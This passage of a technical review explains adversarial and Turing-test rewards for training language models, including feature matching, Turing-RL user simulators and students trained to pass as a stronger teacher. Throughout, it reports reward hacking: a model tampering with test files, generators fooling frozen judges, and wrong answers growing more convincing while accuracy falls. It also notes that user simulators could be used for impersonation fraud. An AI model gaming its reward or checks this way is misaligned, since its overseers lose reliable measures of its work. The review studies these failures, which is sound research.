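When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. Story length then swung widely during training, as in the earlier cycle between brief and long replies, and the judge's reward stayed lower. Damani and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, in at most three sentences each. The discriminator read only these descriptions, and training became steadier.

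This solution requires a developer to decide in advance which features matter. Even with ideal training, the generator matches people only on the features in φ. A story could have a human-like plot and tone and still be full of phrases that language models overuse, because a short description would probably leave them out. The describing model is also another judge that the generator could learn to exploit, by writing stories that the model misdescribes.

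Adversarial training was supposed to make lists of desirable properties unnecessary, and φ partly brings them back. It requires less specification than a handwritten reward, though. A developer has to name tone as a property to compare, but doesn't have to say how many stories should be ominous, because the discriminator learns that from the examples.

In the puzzle task, φ dropped the reasoning, so the model was free to try many combinations before answering, even if the demonstrations reasoned differently. Because φ kept the test file as well as the solution file, the discriminator could see tampering with the test, which it could not have detected directly from the solution file alone.

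Damani and colleagues also note that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it. Their method needs a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations, and they leave noisy verifiers and small sets of demonstrations to future work.

### Matching features without a discriminator

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the instability by doing without a discriminator. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning, uses a frozen copy of the starting model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called features, taken from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model's layers. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the generator's text and those of the example text. Zhang, Gan and colleagues had also matched features in 2017, but took them from a discriminator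 that kept changing.

The generator writes n continuations of the same opening. If f_j is the list of features for continuation j and f* is the list for the real continuation, the reward is

r_j = 2 f_j · f* − (2/(n − 1)) × sum over the other continuations k of f_j · f_k

The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so the total is large when the lists are similar. The first term rewards a continuation for resembling the real one. The second penalizes it for resembling the generator's other continuations, which discourages mode collapse.

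The second term also lets the features stay fixed without the runaway that a frozen discriminator causes. Suppose the only feature is whether a reply is brief or long, and people are brief 60% of the time. If the generator is brief with probability q, a brief reply gets a reward of 1.2 − 2q on average and a long one gets 2q − 1.2. At q = 0.2, brief replies get 0.8 and long ones get −0.8. At q = 1, the two values are reversed. At q = 0.6, both are 0, so the reward doesn't push q in either direction.

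Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to write code. The last column of the table measures how badly each model predicts new reference code.

| Training | Solved with most probable tokens | Solved within 16 attempts | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
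| Unit tests as the reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Feature matching was about as accurate as training on unit tests, even though it didn't use the tests, and it predicted the reference code better than supervised fine-tuning did. Training on unit tests made the model much worse at prediction. Feature matching was not always more accurate, however. When fine-tuning came first, the model trained on unit tests solved 52.9% of problems in a single random attempt, compared with 51.0% for feature matching.

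Using a 7-billion-parameter model to supply the features made little difference, but Bou and colleagues found that larger discriminators helped. This may be because a discriminator can learn to detect whatever still distinguishes the generator's text, while a frozen network's features stay the same. Two sets of texts can also differ even when every feature has the same average in both.

Feature matching is slower than supervised fine-tuning, and Jelassi and colleagues have tested it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. During training, their generator produced only eight tokens at a time. The plot of a story or an altered test file takes far more tokens, so it isn't yet clear whether fixed features could detect the problems that VARL's discriminator detected.

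## 2026: the Turing test itself as a reward

A large language model can act as the interrogator in a Turing test without special training. Given a person's real reply and a generated one, it can estimate which one the person wrote, and that estimate can serve as the reward. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method, which they call Turing-RL, to train a model to write like particular people.

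### Imitating a particular user

Their model is a user simulator, which plays the user's part in a conversation. Developers can use simulators to train and test assistants, and social scientists can use them to study behavior. Ordinary chatbots are bad at this role. Even GPT-5 passed as the user little more often than an untrained model with 8 billion parameters, because it wrote long, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant's.

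Earlier simulators learned to match the one reply that the user actually wrote. But the same person could have said many different things at that point, so Wang and colleagues reward any reply that could pass as that user's. They worked with two collections of text, one of people's chats with AI assistants and one of Reddit discussions. Training goes like this:

1. Set aside a few of each user's past conversations as a history, and have another model summarize the user's habits in a short persona.
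2. Fine-tune the generator, Qwen3-8B, on real replies, each with a passage of reasoning that might have led to it.
3. Have the generator read a new conversation, along with the history and persona, and write four possible replies.
4. Show the judge, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the history, the conversation, the real reply and one generated reply, with the two replies in random order.
5. Convert the judge's rating into a reward, and update the generator with GRPO.

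The judge gives a rating from 1 (sure the person wrote the real reply) to 7 (sure the person wrote the generated one), where 4 means it can't tell.

The judge follows a long set of instructions. It gives each reply up to one point for responding to the right thing, up to one for having a goal that suits this user, and up to one for matching the user's style and length. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as copying old messages or sounding like an assistant, and the result determines the rating.

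In one published example, a user who typed in lowercase had asked where rain comes from, and the assistant offered to explain the water cycle. The generator wrote "What is the water cycle?", while the real user had written "is it safe to drink the rain". The judge found the generated reply slightly more relevant but marked it down for its capital letter and question mark. The totals were 2.0 and 2.8, which gave a rating of 3.

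These instructions bring back the kind of list that Li and colleagues hoped to avoid by using a discriminator. The instructions name overused dashes, semicolons and emojis as signs of an assistant, and a generator can learn to avoid those without writing any more like the user.

### Capping the reward

If s is the judge's rating, the reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A rating of 4 earns 0.5, and ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because the judge in early runs had rated some replies as much more human than the real ones, which they regarded as reward hacking.

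The cap removes the incentive to raise a rating from 5 to 7, but a 5 still earns more than a 4. If a model imitates a user perfectly, the judge can't tell them apart, so it should rate the model's replies above 4 as often as below. If half the ratings are 3 and half are 5, the average reward is 0.5. A model that always gets a 5 earns 0.67, so the reward still favors replies that seem more human than the user's own. Lowering the cap to 4 wouldn't quite solve this, because the perfect imitator would then average 0.42 and a model that never fell below 4 would earn 0.5.

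The judge also stays fixed throughout training, as the frozen discriminator did when GAD's student began hacking its reward. A small KL penalty gives Turing-RL some protection against reward hacking by keeping the generator near its fine-tuned starting point. Replies also lose reward if their length is too far from the real reply's, which for chat means below 60% or above 140% of it. The history helps too, because no single style will suit every user.

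### Success or overshoot?

Wang and colleagues compared Turing-RL with two other rewards, starting from the same fine-tuned model:

- **Similarity.** A language model picks out up to three key points in the real reply and scores how well the generated reply covers them, with a deduction for irrelevant additions.
- **Log probability.** The generator writes some reasoning, and the reward is the average log probability per token that it then gives to the real reply. This encourages reasoning that makes the real reply easier to predict.

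A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the results on the same scale of 1 to 7. Turing-RL averaged about 4.3 on chat and 3.8 on Reddit, higher than both alternatives. Its replies also covered the content of the real ones about as well as those of the model trained for similarity. Turing-RL also scored highest on a set of task-oriented conversations, such as booking a ride, with an average of 3.86, compared with 3.65 for the similarity model and 3.27 for the fine-tuned model. But Sonnet applied much the same criteria as the training judge, so its ratings partly measure how well the generator had learned those criteria.

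The human test is more independent. Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people through Prolific. The participants read a user's history and chose which of two replies that user had written. The table shows how often they picked the generated reply. Each figure is based on 600 choices, and the margins of error are 5 to 6 points.

| Model | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
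| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL raised the fooling rate from 41% to 50%, as intended, but the similarity reward did about as well. On chat, Turing-RL reached 57%, a statistically significant lead over the other two models, which were already at the 50% target. Because Turing-RL overshot that target, the chat model was better before this training if the only goal is to be indistinguishable from a human. GPT-4.5 overshot by more in Jones and Bergen's games.

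The 57% rate could count as a success because people may be poor judges of these replies. They typically spent less than a minute on each choice, and a rate near 50% can mean that they missed real differences. Sonnet rated Turing-RL's chat replies far above those of the other trained models, so it probably noticed flaws in theirs that people had missed. Turing-RL most likely corrected some of those flaws and then went slightly too far, since Sonnet's average rating of 4.3 is also a little above the midpoint.

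Wang and colleagues compared Sonnet's verdict with the majority vote of about six people for 50 users in each collection. Sonnet was at least as accurate as people in most conditions, and about equal to them for Turing-RL's chat replies. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet because it excluded cases that Sonnet rated 4, while people had to choose every time.

They also warn that if the judge has systematic blind spots, a simulator may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more human-like. A model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is also well suited to impersonating that person, and someone could use it to fabricate messages or commit fraud on a large scale. They recommend safeguards such as watermarks and detectors for generated text.

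### Any model as judge or target

Mitropolsky and colleagues had proposed a Turing test without human participants a month earlier, in May 2026. In their Generalized Turing Test, a model B questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different model, A, instructed to imitate B. B can ask any number of questions before classifying the partner as a copy or an imitator. A passes if B's accuracy is at most 50% plus a small margin. That accuracy is the average of the rates at which B accepts its own copies and rejects the imitator. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 rejected it in 36 of 38 games but accepted its own copies in only 7 of 39, for an overall accuracy of about 56%. Gemini came close to passing mainly because GPT-5.4 also rejected most of its own copies.

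A second version, the Universal Turing Test, adds a separate judge, D, which has to distinguish B from A's imitation of B. Pass rates depend heavily on the judge, so passing with one judge is little evidence that a model would pass with another. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 96% of Claude Opus 4.6's imitations of other models, while Gemini accepted 3%. DeepSeek accepted most imitations by every model, and Gemini rejected almost all of them.

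To be indistinguishable to every possible judge, a model would have to match B's whole distribution of replies in every context. A reward from one judge requires only that this judge can't find the difference with the evidence it has. More evidence can greatly change the result. When Gemini was imitating Claude, Claude was right about 40% of the time with one question, but 90% of the time with three or more.

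Mitropolsky and colleagues ran the test on nine models, and the resulting ranking broadly agreed with standard leaderboards. This suggests that the games measure ability to some extent, but style also affects the results. When they told Claude to ignore style and identity and rely on its partner's performance on tasks, it detected 28% of Qwen3 32B's imitations, down from 96%. It detected 60% when they also told it to ask the hardest questions it could check. A student trained to fool such a judge might therefore improve its score by copying the judge's manner without becoming more capable.

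### Passing as the teacher

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this. A small student model answers questions, and a stronger teacher judges whether it wrote each answer itself. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each question:

1. The student writes four answers.
2. The teacher sees the question and one answer at a time, and has to reply 1 if it wrote the answer or 0 if it didn't.
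3. The reward is log p, where p is the probability the teacher gives to replying 1.
4. GRPO makes the answers with higher rewards more probable, with a small KL penalty.

If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the teacher's raw scores for the two replies, then

p = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₀)

Because of the logarithm, raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so the student can still learn when p is low for all its answers. In a short trial on two of the four kinds of question, this reward improved accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for p itself and 7.3 for the teacher's yes-or-no verdict alone.

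The teacher doesn't write any answers during training, and neither model sees the correct ones. The researchers trained the student separately on commonsense questions, school mathematics, programming and database queries, with 1,000 questions for each. They repeated every run three times and then tested the student on new questions.

They also trained the same student in three other ways: by having the teacher judge whether each answer was correct, by rewarding answers that passed a verifier, and by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers. The table shows the average percentage of new questions that each model got right.

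| Model | Commonsense | Mathematics | Programming | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 57.9 | 55.7 | 38.8 | 47.9 |
| Passing as the teacher | 70.3 | 68.8 | 44.3 | 59.8 |
| Teacher judges correctness | 71.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 | 40.6 |
| Verifier | 69.0 | 71.9 | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 71.3 | 68.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 |
| Teacher | 83.7 | 96.3 | 67.1 | 78.2 |

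Training to pass as the teacher improved accuracy by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points, and all twelve runs did better than the starting model. The method was always within 3.1 points of the best alternative. Most differences between methods are too small to rank them, because repeated runs of the same method often differed by several points. The 40.6 figure is low because one of the three runs scored zero, while the other two scored about 61%. In the run that scored zero, the student had started surrounding its queries with explanations, which the test didn't accept.

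These results are good evidence that a student can become more capable by learning to pass as a stronger model, but they don't show that asking the teacher who wrote an answer works better than asking whether it is correct. The teacher can answer either question without writing a solution, and the two rewards worked about equally well apart from the run that failed. The teacher's answers to the two questions were also strongly correlated, so the reward for passing as the teacher may largely be an indirect measure of correctness.

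In 2017, Li and colleagues compared their discriminator to Turing's human judge and used its score as a reinforcement learning reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* therefore mistakenly credits Turing-RL with the first use of a form of Turing test as a reward. Training a student to pass as a stronger model wasn't new either, since GAD did this in 2025 with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. However, GAD needed the teacher's answers to train a separate discriminator, while in *Uncovering* the teacher itself judges the student.

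### Correctness and formatting

The question "Did you write this?" can teach mathematics because the teacher is usually right about these problems, so a wrong answer is less likely to be its own. Among questions to which the student gave both right and wrong answers, the right answers received higher rewards on average for 71% of commonsense questions, 83% of mathematics questions, 78% of programming questions and 90% of database questions.

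The researchers also edited the student's answers to separate the effect of correctness from that of formatting. They took 100 correct answers of each kind and made each one wrong with a small change, such as replacing 796 with 797 at the end of a calculation. Separately, they added the line "Candidate response" at the top, which left the answer correct. The table shows the typical factor by which each edit changed the teacher's probability. Making an answer wrong usually lowered the probability, while the added line could raise or lower it.

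| Kind of question | Making the answer wrong | Adding the line |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 12 | 2.2 |
| Programming | 17 | 1.8 |
| Database queries | 72 | 1.8 |

Correctness clearly affected the reward more than this line did, but the test has limits. In the mathematics and commonsense answers, the edit changed only the final answer, which then contradicted the reasoning above it, and that contradiction may have lowered the reward. For 30 of the 100 database queries, the edit added an instruction to return no results, which few programmers would write. One added line is also a very narrow test of style. The experiment doesn't measure how much copying the teacher's vocabulary or way of laying out an argument would raise a student's reward.

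The reward can also reflect partial success. In one programming run, the researchers examined groups in which all four programs failed, so a verifier would give each zero, but some passed more tests than others. When two such programs were compared, the one that passed more tests received the higher reward 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the four kinds of question, the verifier's rewards were identical in 74% to 93% of groups, while the teacher's were identical in at most 1.1%. Some of the extra differences in the teacher's rewards must be noise, though, and GRPO can amplify that noise.

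### Higher rewards without better answers

More than half of each gain came in the first 500 of 2,000 updates, and the student was often most accurate before the final update. The student saw every question twice during training. On the second pass, the teacher's average probability of claiming the student's answers as its own was higher in all twelve runs, but the student got fewer answers right in two of them. The larger of these two drops in accuracy was 3.9 points, in mathematics.

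The clearest sign of trouble is in the database runs, where the teacher's average probability of claiming a wrong query rose from 36–40% in the first pass to 47–49% in the second. For correct queries it stayed near 95%. So the student was getting more queries right, but its wrong ones were also becoming more convincing.

The worst result was in mathematics with a different teacher, GPT-5 Mini. Accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%, while GPT-5 Mini claimed 88% of the student's answers, up from 85%. With the same teacher, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on commonsense, 6.9 on programming and 15.6 on database queries. Each kind of question had only a single run. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5 Mini's probabilities, so the researchers asked it about each answer ten times and set the reward to log((m + 1)/12), where m is the number of times it claimed the answer.

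The student had started writing its final answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation that the test doesn't accept, so the fall doesn't mean its mathematics got that much worse. But the fall does show that a judge can keep approving answers that have become useless for their intended purpose. GPT-5 Mini had also claimed most of the answers at the start, so the student had little to learn from it.

The reward has no cap, which creates the same problem as in Turing-RL. Training pushes p toward 1, but in a check before training, DeepSeek, the teacher, gave its own mathematics answers an average p of only 43%. In one run the student's average reached 46%, although it solved only 67% of new problems and the teacher solved 96%. The two averages come from different samples of answers, so the small difference between them may not be real. But they suggest that the student's answers were already nearly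 indistinguishable from the teacher's by this measure, while the student was still far less capable.

Other judges have been fooled much more badly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained it to prefer the ones it accepted. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead.

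The room for such inflation depends on the student's accuracy. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

share accepted − share correct = (1 − a)f − am

The overrating can't exceed 1 − a, so a model that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. The student in the teacher experiment began with between 39% and 58% of its answers correct, so its score could have been inflated substantially. It still improved, perhaps because its judge was much more capable. But a stronger judge isn't a complete safeguard. In Zhou's experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after one round. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% after that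 round, even though all three had to agree.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the solution. A teacher could also commit to an answer first, but it would then have to solve every problem, and the reward would depend on agreeing with the teacher's solution instead of passing as the teacher.

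The researchers also decided against a more literal version of Turing's game, in which the teacher is shown one of its own answers beside the student's and has to pick out its own. They tested this version without training on it and concluded that it was too unstable to use as a reward. For the same pair of answers, the teacher's probability of choosing the student's was 54 to 69 percentage points higher when the student's came first. Even if the order were randomized, the noise from a bias this large could easily outweigh any real difference among only four answers.

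So far the evidence comes from one small student, two teachers and 1,000 training questions of each kind. The teachers may also have seen some of the public test questions during their own training. In both this experiment and Turing-RL, only the generator learns. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* gives training the judge alongside the generator as the main goal for future work, and suggests letting the judge choose the next question as a first step.
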